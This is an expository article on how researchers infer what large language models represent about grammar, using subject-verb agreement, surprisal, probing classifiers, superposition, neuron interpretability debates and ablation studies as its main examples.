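# The opacity of large language models and the use of behavioural tests to infer what they represent about language

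## What a language model computes and what it means for it to represent grammar

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text without giving it rules of grammar, yet the text it produces is almost always grammatical. For about a decade, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what such models represent about language. They can study a model from the outside by giving it sentences and recording its outputs. They can also study the inside of an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that training produced.

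Much of this research relies on subject-verb agreement in English. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb. A program that matched each verb to the nearest noun would write "is". Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, uses this sentence to explain that agreement interests linguists because the verb has to agree with the head of the subject phrase, wherever it appears, so getting it right seems to take more than word order.

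### From a sentence to a probability

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model, processes a sentence. Larger models work in much the same way, though some details differ.

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it takes as input and predicts. Pythia-70M has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. A frequent word is a single token, while a rarer word is split into pieces that need not match its grammatical parts. In Millière's example, GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". If "keys" is a single token, the model does not receive the plural ending as a separate unit. It receives one arbitrary number for "key" and another for "keys", and it has to learn any connection between them during training.

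Each token number picks out a row in a large table, and the row is a vector, a list of 512 numbers. The table belongs to the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that stay the same for every text. The numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text are its activations. Every token in the sentence now has a running vector of its own, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, six in Pythia-70M. Each layer adds two contributions to the vector of each token:

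new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward part

Attention heads are the only components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and GPT-3 has 9,216 of them. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of weights to produce a "query", a "key" and a "value" ("key" here is unrelated to the word "keys" in the example sentence). To update the vector at "cabinet", the head multiplies the query of "cabinet" with the key of every token up to that point, turns the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. If "keys" gets a high score, the mix consists mostly of its value, so information about "keys" ends up in the vector at "cabinet".

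The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. One matrix expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function transforms them, and a second matrix shrinks the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is called a neuron.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "cabinet" by a vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, including one for "is" and one for "are". In training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

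Solinsky and Pakhomov described a likely route for carrying a subject's number to the place where the verb is due before they looked for it in a model. In the example of the keys and the cabinet, the vector at "keys" would contain a component that marks a plural noun, probably from the initial table onwards. In some later layer, an attention head's query at "cabinet" would match its key at "keys" because both carry a marker for the subject of the coming verb. The head would then copy the plural component to "cabinet", and its output matrix would convert it into a component that amounts to "produce a plural verb". The vectors of "are", "have" and "do" share that component, so their scores would go up.

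Solinsky and Pakhomov then searched the model with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into short lists of components. They found components of the expected kinds, and when they removed the plural ones, the model produced singular verbs. The singular components had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Some components did not fit the expected kinds neatly. One seemed to mark plural nouns for people, such as "children", and another mattered only when other words stood between subject and verb. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results.

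### String probability, surprisal and grammaticality

Since the model gives a probability for each possible next token, it also gives one for a whole sentence. This string probability is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisals are easier to work with than probabilities because they can be added instead of multiplied.

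| Token | Probability in context | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| keys | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| to | 1/4 | 2 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 |
| cabinet | 1/128 | 7 |
| are | 1/4 | 2 |
| on | 1/16 | 4 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 |
| table | 1/8 | 3 |
| Whole sentence | about 1 in 8.6 billion | 33 |

Suppose "is" has a probability of 1/32 (5 bits) after "The keys to the cabinet", and the later words keep their values. The ungrammatical sentence then totals 36 bits, so it is eight times less probable than the grammatical one, as it should be. Now replace "cabinet" with "sarcophagus", at an invented 17 bits. "The keys to the sarcophagus are on the table" is grammatical, but it totals 43 bits, which makes it 128 times less probable than the ungrammatical sentence about the cabinet.

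Real models behave like this too. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People seldom write about several moons, and a good model of text should reflect that.

Grammaticality is distinct from both probability and acceptability. A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of the language, however unlikely anyone is to say it. The standard example is Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which was very improbable when he made it up, but which speakers recognise as grammatical. Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to speakers. It depends on grammar but also, as Hu and colleagues point out, on whether the meaning is plausible. Linguists cannot observe grammaticality directly, so they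 ask speakers to judge acceptability and infer the rules from those judgements. Researchers who work with models make a similar inference from probability, usually by comparing minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect that makes only one of them grammatical.

### What it takes to represent the number of the subject

In machine learning, "representation" often means any activation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes this thin sense from the one philosophers of cognitive science use, in which a representation helps explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. A language model trivially has representations of the keys sentence in the thin sense, but it might not have them in the richer sense.

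Harding proposes three criteria. For a pattern of activations to represent a property such as the number of the subject, it should carry information about that property, the system should use that information to perform its task, and it should be possible for the activations to get the property wrong. "Information" has an exact meaning here. The mutual information between two variables is the uncertainty about one of them minus the uncertainty that remains once the other is known:

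I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

If half the subjects in a set of sentences are singular and half are plural, the uncertainty H about a subject's number is 1 bit. If an activation always determines the number, no uncertainty remains, so the activation carries 1 bit of information about it. The activation carries no information about number if its values have the same distribution for singular and plural subjects.

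A system can carry information about something without representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone who uses the map to find the station relies on the information about the streets, not the ink, so on Yetman's account the map represents only the streets. To represent a feature, the account requires a system to have information about it that the system can exploit, that enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

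Yetman leaves out Harding's requirement that error be possible. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should explain failures, as when a model takes "waltzes" in "John danced waltzes across the room" for a verb. Yetman replies that someone who reads an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost every time, so the accuracy of a representation does not by itself explain success or failure. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes little difference for subject number, because both accounts require that the activations carry the information and that the model uses it.

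The rival explanation is that the model uses a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not include 13 × 13, and a model that had only stored sentences would similarly fail on new ones. Language models often do well on inputs unlike those in their training data, which Yetman takes as strong evidence against a pure table. A looser table could treat similar inputs alike, but sorting new sentences by syntactic pattern already requires some internal stand-in for the pattern, and Yetman argues that using such a stand-in is one way of having representations.

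### Three levels of evidence

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguishes behavioural, representational and mechanistic levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence supports the claim that a model behaves as if it had information about the subject's number, representational evidence the claim that a researcher can read this information from the model's activations, and mechanistic evidence the claim that the model uses it.

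Researchers working at the behavioural level treat the model as a black box. In a 2016 study that Millière describes, Tal Linzen and colleagues fed sentences from Wikipedia into an older type of language model and checked whether it gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. It erred on 6.78 per cent of simple sentences, but did much worse than chance when four misleading nouns came between the subject and the verb. The model could therefore have scored well on simple sentences by the crude method of matching the verb to nearby nouns, which only the harder sentences revealed. Later models, such as BERT, handled the harder sentences too. They probably don't rely on this crude method, but their results don't show what inside the model produces the right verb.

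At the representational level, researchers ask what a model's activations contain. They usually train a small model to read off a property, here singular or plural, from the large model's activations. If the small model succeeds on new sentences, the information is probably there. Despite this level's name, success does not establish representation in the sense of Harding or Yetman. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives the standard caution that a model need not rely on what others can decode from it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found, for example, that some of the components that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M have no effect on the verb. The decodable information can also be a very small part of what the activations contain. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a classifier could recover speech sounds with some accuracy from the top layers of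 one speech model, yet those sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variation in the activations.

At the mechanistic level, researchers change a model's activations and observe the effect on its output. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found directions in BERT's activation space that separate singular from plural subjects, then moved the activations to the opposite side. Reversing the number in this way should make the model choose the wrong verb form nearly every time, whereas erasing it should produce errors about half the time. BERT chose the correct form in 91.7 per cent of cases before the change, and the wrong one in 84.6 per cent after a change at the eighth layer. When Hao and Linzen changed only the vector at the subject, the error rate was 42.5 per cent, so by that layer the information was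 no longer held only at the subject.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single direction that governs agreement in each of six models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In Schiffman's example, "The key next to the cabinets", flipping that direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Flipping it throughout a longer text made GPT-2 Medium write that "all men is created equal". This is about as direct as evidence can be that a model uses an encoding. A failed intervention would be harder to interpret because, as Hao and Linzen note, the model might use an encoding that the method cannot find.

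The term "probing" blurs these distinctions because researchers use it for two different practices. Van Duijn and colleagues use "probing" for giving models tasks to examine their behaviour, and "linear probing" for training a classifier on activations. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) covers only the classifiers. The two practices need separate names. A behavioural test gives a model a task and evaluates only its outputs, including the probabilities it computes. A probing classifier is a small model trained to predict a property from another model's activations.

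Researchers infer what a model represents from its behaviour partly because they can't always inspect its weights. A behavioural test works on any model, including those whose developers keep the weights private, and its scores can be compared with human scores on the same sentences. Experiments on a model's internals also depend on behaviour, since Hao and Linzen could tell that they had reversed the grammatical number only because the verbs changed. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for methods that intervene on models, notes that language models are much easier to experiment on than human brains, yet remain largely uninterpretable. Even with full access, the 512 numbers at "cabinet" have no labels to show which of them, or which combination of them, relate to the plural of "keys".

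## Why the inside of a large model is hard to read

The numbers at "cabinet" have no labels because training produces them without anybody deciding what each should stand for. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explained in 2023 that researchers know the exact mathematics of a trained network, including the simple operation each neuron performs, but don't understand why those operations lead to the behaviour they observe.

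A large model computes a great many internal numbers, and a single number may help encode several things. When a researcher removes a component to find out what it does, other components may make up for the loss. For many models, outsiders can't see the internal numbers at all.

### How much there is to inspect

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers, each with 128 attention heads and 53,248 neurons, for a total of 16,128 heads and about 6.7 million neurons. Each neuron computes a separate activation for every token. The sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." has ten tokens if each word and the full stop are single tokens, so it produces about 67 million neuron activations. Looking at all of them, at one per second, would take more than two years.

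The heads also compute the proportions in which they mix information from different tokens. Each head computes one proportion for the first token, two for the second, and so on up to ten for the tenth, which makes 55 per head and 887,040 for the whole model. Most papers call these proportions attention weights, but they are activations, because the model computes them anew for each text.

| | Pythia-70M | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
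|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 32 | 126 |
| Length of each token's running vector | 512 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Attention heads | 48 | 1,024 | 16,128 |
| Attention proportions, ten tokens | 2,640 | 56,320 | 887,040 |
| Neurons | 12,288 | 458,752 | 6,709,248 |
| Neuron activations, ten tokens | 122,880 | 4,587,520 | 67,092,480 |

Size also affects which models researchers study. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines three models with between 348,000 and 458,000 neurons, partly because larger ones would have needed more computing power than was available.

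Most of the 67 million activations may have little to do with the verb, and for some behaviours the relevant set is tiny. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups of neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions. It counts a group as necessary if removing it substantially changes the next-token probabilities, and as sufficient if the probabilities stay nearly the same when all other neurons in the same layers are removed. For one common linguistic behaviour, six neurons spread over six layers, together with four neurons that are always active, largely preserved the prediction. The median divergence from the original probabilities was 0.053, where 0 means no change. The test left the attention heads and the other layers intact, so the ten neurons do not produce the behaviour on their own. Many prompts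 remained unexplained, either because the model spreads the computation over many neurons or because the search missed the right group.

### Neurons with several apparent jobs

Early attempts to read models neuron by neuron suggested that most neurons do not have a single recognisable function. If they did, this method would be slow but possible. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, for example, one neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated functions polysemantic.

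Language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts two results from 2023. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

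The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to encode three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the activations of the two neurons when only that feature is present. To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later part of the network multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the products. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero then removes the false readings. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature gives a reading of 0.5, half its proper strength.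 If all three are present, the activations cancel out and no information is left.

Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Many topics of conversation fit this description, but grammatical number fits it less well because nearly every English sentence has a singular or plural subject. The example also shows why a researcher who examined neurons one at a time would fail to identify features stored in superposition. The first neuron is positive for A and negative for B and C, and the researcher could not tell from its activations alone that the network is storing three separate features.

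Longer vectors leave much more room for features. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In the 16,384-entry running vector of Llama 3.1 405B, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√16,384, or 1/128, so one feature would distort the reading of another by less than 1 per cent. These distortions add up, and with 100 other features present at the same strength, they would typically come to about 10/128, or 8 per cent.

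*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but a network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, two neurons could encode just two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron would respond equally to both features, yet a researcher who knew the directions could separate them perfectly. Hao and Linzen's direction for subject number in BERT could involve many entries of the vector because of superposition, or only because the features do not line up with individual neurons.

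Researchers can recover a network's features exactly by finding the right directions if the network has only rotated them. But if it represents more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap, and researchers have to work out which ones produced each activation. Much of the field has assumed that features overlap in this way and has trained a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

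### The dispute over "clean" neurons

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Neurons in current language models can have positive or negative activations, and the essay counts each sign, or pole, as a separate unit. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

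On this account, a neuron starts with one function and gains others by extension, so the resulting mixture can look odd. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Poor tools can also make a neuron's functions look less related than they are. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool considered only the text before each activation. Researchers later noticed that the neuron often detected that the word "boat" was about to appear.

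Further evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after changes to its architecture that left its size and training data the same. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that runs short of neurons should start to use the same neurons for unrelated features. The smaller versions instead had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car. This is good evidence about InceptionV1, but language models do a different task and have a different architecture. The estimate for Qwen3-32B comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing.

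A determined reader can find a common thread in almost any set of texts, so a description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The feed-forward part of each layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

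Telling a passage about Colorado from random text is fairly easy, so Tigges and colleagues also ran a more informative test. They removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had guessed, token by token, from the neuron's description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. They also concede that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second function related to tornadoes.

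They then tested how many neurons matter at any one time. In each layer they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's loss, which is its average surprisal per token, rose by 2.9 per cent. A rise of that size would add about one bit to the 33-bit surprisal of the sentence about the keys, roughly halving its probability. The grammatical and ungrammatical versions of that sentence differed by three bits. An average can also hide a much larger error on a rare construction, so a small rise in loss does not guarantee that the model's grammar is intact.

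The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, that these figures came from only one model. The group repeated the measurement on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and determined how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

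| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In its reply, inneratom-ai also questions how far Goodfire's choice of model affected the result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, Goodfire's rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. When the group ranked all active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent to stay within the same limit. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted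 the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

These results don't contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because they concern how many neurons a model needs, not what each one does. The group's separate study on labelling neurons is meant to test that claim. Even if both sides are right, the model would still be hard to read. If the neurons of the largest Gemma 3 model were as legible as Cammarata estimates Qwen3-32B's to be, and the 286,000 needed for a token were typical of the rest, between 6,000 and 11,000 of those 286,000 would still make no sense to anyone.

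Other researchers had already begun to return to neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the components that sparse autoencoders find. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* reports that, for subject-verb agreement, sets of neurons were as sparse as those components and as faithful to the model's behaviour. So a second model may not be necessary, at least for the agreement in the keys sentence.

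A neuron can also look confusing when judged by what activates it but simple when judged by its output. Its input side determines when it becomes active, and its output side is a fixed vector that it adds to the running vector in proportion to its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) concentrates on the output side. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Like the "John" neuron, one that promoted plural verbs after many kinds of subject might look incoherent until someone examined its output.

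Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could read the fact even though no single neuron contained it.

Superposition might still occur elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the running vectors but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. This is partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The running vectors also need compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, 6.7 million neurons all add their outputs to vectors of 16,384 numbers. If Linsefors is right, legible neurons would solve only part of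 the problem, because researchers who look for the plural at "cabinet" usually look in the running vector.

Cammarata's essay also met with more general scepticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did not significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of top models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 per cent, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

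Potts made that objection before Goodfire published its technical paper, which offers much more than a hunch. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. A label such as "active after plural subjects" does not explain how the model recognises a plural subject, or how the neuron's output combines with thousands of others to produce "are". Someone could label nearly every neuron and still understand very little of the computation. Cammarata accepts that it is still unknown how much combinations of neurons matter.

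### Components that compensate for one another

To find out whether a model uses a component, researchers often remove it and check whether the output changes. This method, called ablation, gives a misleading answer if the rest of the model reacts to the removal.

The standard example comes from GPT-2. Given "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". Researchers identified three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. On such prompts, the right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate, which leaves the odds at about 10 to 1.

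McGrath and colleagues described a similar phenomenon in 2023 in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind. When they removed one attention layer, a later layer contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They also found that some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the most likely token, but do so less when an attention layer is removed.

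This second finding suggests that a model can appear to repair itself even when it has no backup component. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of "are", and a later layer always subtracts two thirds of whatever the head adds, leaving a net contribution of 1. If the head is removed, the later layer has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 1 instead of 3. The smaller drop makes it look as though a backup component has supplied the other 2, even though there is no such component.

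*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is of this kind, and finds that components already oppose each other in the intact model. In the task with the names, it identified seven heads that respond systematically to changes in the components they oppose, and all seven act as counterweights. The paper also cites work by Oskin on 18 models, in which the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those in its favour. The model can still predict that token because only the difference between its score and those of other tokens matters.

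The same paper reviews further explanations from Rushing and Nanda, who attributed part of the repair to layer normalisation, which rescales the running vector to a standard size. When a component disappears, the rescaling can make the remaining ones count for more. They attributed another part to a few neurons that counteract erasure.

Backups and counterweights can operate together. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one after another. The backup response grew, while the heads that normally suppress copying weakened until their suppression had almost disappeared by the tenth removal. A narrower experiment left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to certain later heads. The suppressing heads still weakened, but the backup heads hardly reacted. The backups must therefore depend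 on something other than that direct input, which makes them difficult to trace.

Backups are also difficult to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measurements of individual components in the intact model may not be enough to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that has no role. Removing either one changes nothing as long as the main components work. A researcher could remove components in combination, but Llama 3.1 405B has about 130 million possible pairs of heads and about 700 billion sets of three. The paper's method avoids this search by starting from components that researchers already know are important. It measures the effect of removing each remaining component twice, once with the known set present and once without it, and looks for components whose removal has a larger effect when the known set is absent. The method depends on having the right starting set, since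 it did no better than chance at finding the backups when it started from similar but wrong components.

A negative result from an ablation is therefore weak evidence about agreement. If a researcher removes a head that carries the plural from "keys" to "cabinet" and the model still produces "are", the model may have used that head for agreement until it was removed. Interventions such as Hao and Linzen's and Schiffman's are less affected by this problem because they reverse the number information instead of deleting a component.

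### What outsiders lose when a model is closed

Outsiders cannot do any of these experiments on a model whose weights are private, and they may not even know how many layers and heads it has. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's methods work on models with unpublished architectures, but considers it reasonable to expect that some would. Claims about a closed model's representations or mechanisms therefore rest on its developer's research or on an analogy with open models.

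Behavioural tests remain possible, but their precision depends on whether the provider reveals token probabilities. With full probabilities, a researcher can compute the surprisal of every word in a sentence and compare the two members of a minimal pair exactly. A provider might instead return probabilities only for text that the model generates, so that researchers cannot score sentences of their own choosing, or only for the most likely tokens at each position.

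If the list contains twenty tokens, any token with a probability above 1/21 must be on it. In the invented figures for the keys sentence, "are" has a probability of 1/4 after "cabinet" and would certainly appear, but "is", at 1/32, might not. The researcher would then know only that the probability of "is" is at most that of the twentieth token. That would show that the model prefers "are", but not by how much. If both forms of a verb are rare, the list might contain neither, and the researcher could not compare them.

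If the provider reveals no probabilities, a researcher can still estimate them by having the model continue the same text many times and counting the results. A thousand continuations of "The keys to the cabinet" would yield about 250 with "are" and 31 with "is", enough to compare the two. Rare words require many more continuations. "Keys" follows "The" with a probability of 1/1,024, so a thousand continuations of "The" would contain it about once on average, and there is a 38 per cent chance that none would. The "sarcophagus" of the earlier example, at 17 bits, would appear about once in 131,000 continuations. If the system excludes unlikely tokens when it generates text, as many do, the word would never appear.

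Sampling also depends on the model continuing the text it is given. Developers train chat models to respond to users, so a chat model given "The keys to the cabinet" may reply with a question about the keys instead of completing the sentence. Researchers can instead ask the model which of two sentences is grammatical, but then the answer also depends on how well it handles questions about language.

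## What tools for direct inspection recover and where they fail

Researchers with access to a model's activations can examine them directly instead of sampling a thousand continuations, but they need tools to find specific information, such as the fact that "keys" is plural, in the activations at "cabinet". The simplest tool is the probing classifier. Some other tools change the activations and measure the effect on the output, and others break the activations down into parts that a person can label. These tools have recovered real information about language, but most have also produced plausible results from networks with random weights.

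### Reading a parse tree from activations

To build a probing classifier for grammatical number, a researcher labels the subjects of many sentences as singular or plural, runs the model on the sentences and records the activations at one position in one layer. Training then adjusts a set of weights, one per activation, to make the weighted sum of the activations positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. The researcher tests these weights on new sentences.

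The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, applies the same idea to the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. Linguists can draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In one common scheme, "keys" depends on "are", "to" depends on "keys", and "cabinet" depends on "to". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "keys" and "are" are one link apart, although three words separate them in the sentence. "Cabinet" is right next to "are" in the sentence but three links away in the tree.

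The probe multiplies each word's vector h by a matrix B, which is the same for all words and sentences. Training adjusts B so that squared distances between the projected vectors match distances in the tree, which means minimising

sum over sentences of (1/n²) × sum over word pairs of | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here n is the number of words in the sentence and d(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j. Squaring the distances makes an exact match possible. Suppose the projected vectors put "are" at (0, 0, 0), "keys" at (1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 0) and "cabinet" at (1, 1, 1), so that each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others. The squared distance from "are" to "cabinet" is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which equals the number of links between them. Unsquared distances could not match this tree exactly, because "keys" has three neighbours ("The", "to" and "are") and every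 two of them would have to lie on directly opposite sides of "keys", which is impossible for three points.

A good fit shows that some matrix turns the activations into trees, but much of the syntactic knowledge may come from training the matrix. For Pythia-70M, a matrix with 64 rows would have 32,768 numbers to adjust. Even if the activations contain little more than the identity of each word, training could fit those numbers to the fact that "to" is usually close to nouns in the tree and "the" closer still. Harding's requirement that activations carry information about a property does not rule this out, because activations that only preserve the words of a sentence carry as much information about its tree as the sentence itself does. A good fit therefore leaves open how much of the parsing the model has already done. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites Hewitt and Manning's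 paper among early studies in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this problem. They compared a probe to a craftsperson, whose work depends on skill as well as on the materials. To measure the skill, they gave the probe labels that have nothing to do with language. For parts of speech, the researcher assigns a random label to each word in the vocabulary and then relabels the whole corpus accordingly. "Keys" might become an adverb wherever it occurs, and "cabinet" a pronoun. A probe can only get these labels right by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

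selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe gets 97 per cent of the real labels right and 92 per cent of the random ones, while a simpler probe gets 96 and 70 per cent. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 26 points instead of 5, so its accuracy depends less on memorisation. In experiments on parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer and about as accurate. Memorisation is a concern in this task because most words have one usual part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" a verb regardless of its role in the sentence.

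*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected to control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unknown words. A probe that memorises poorly might still be good at learning rules about context, but the control task would not reveal that.

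*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that obtains labels by prompting the model itself. The probe reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of the probes compared, which would make it the worst probe, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The control score depends partly on the model, whereas Hewitt and Liang had assumed that only the probe could learn random labels because no model would encode them. A model does encode which word it is reading, and some activations make the word easier to recover than others.

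The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. The advice about low selectivity is safer, because high selectivity rules out only one shortcut, memorising words, and a probe may have found another.

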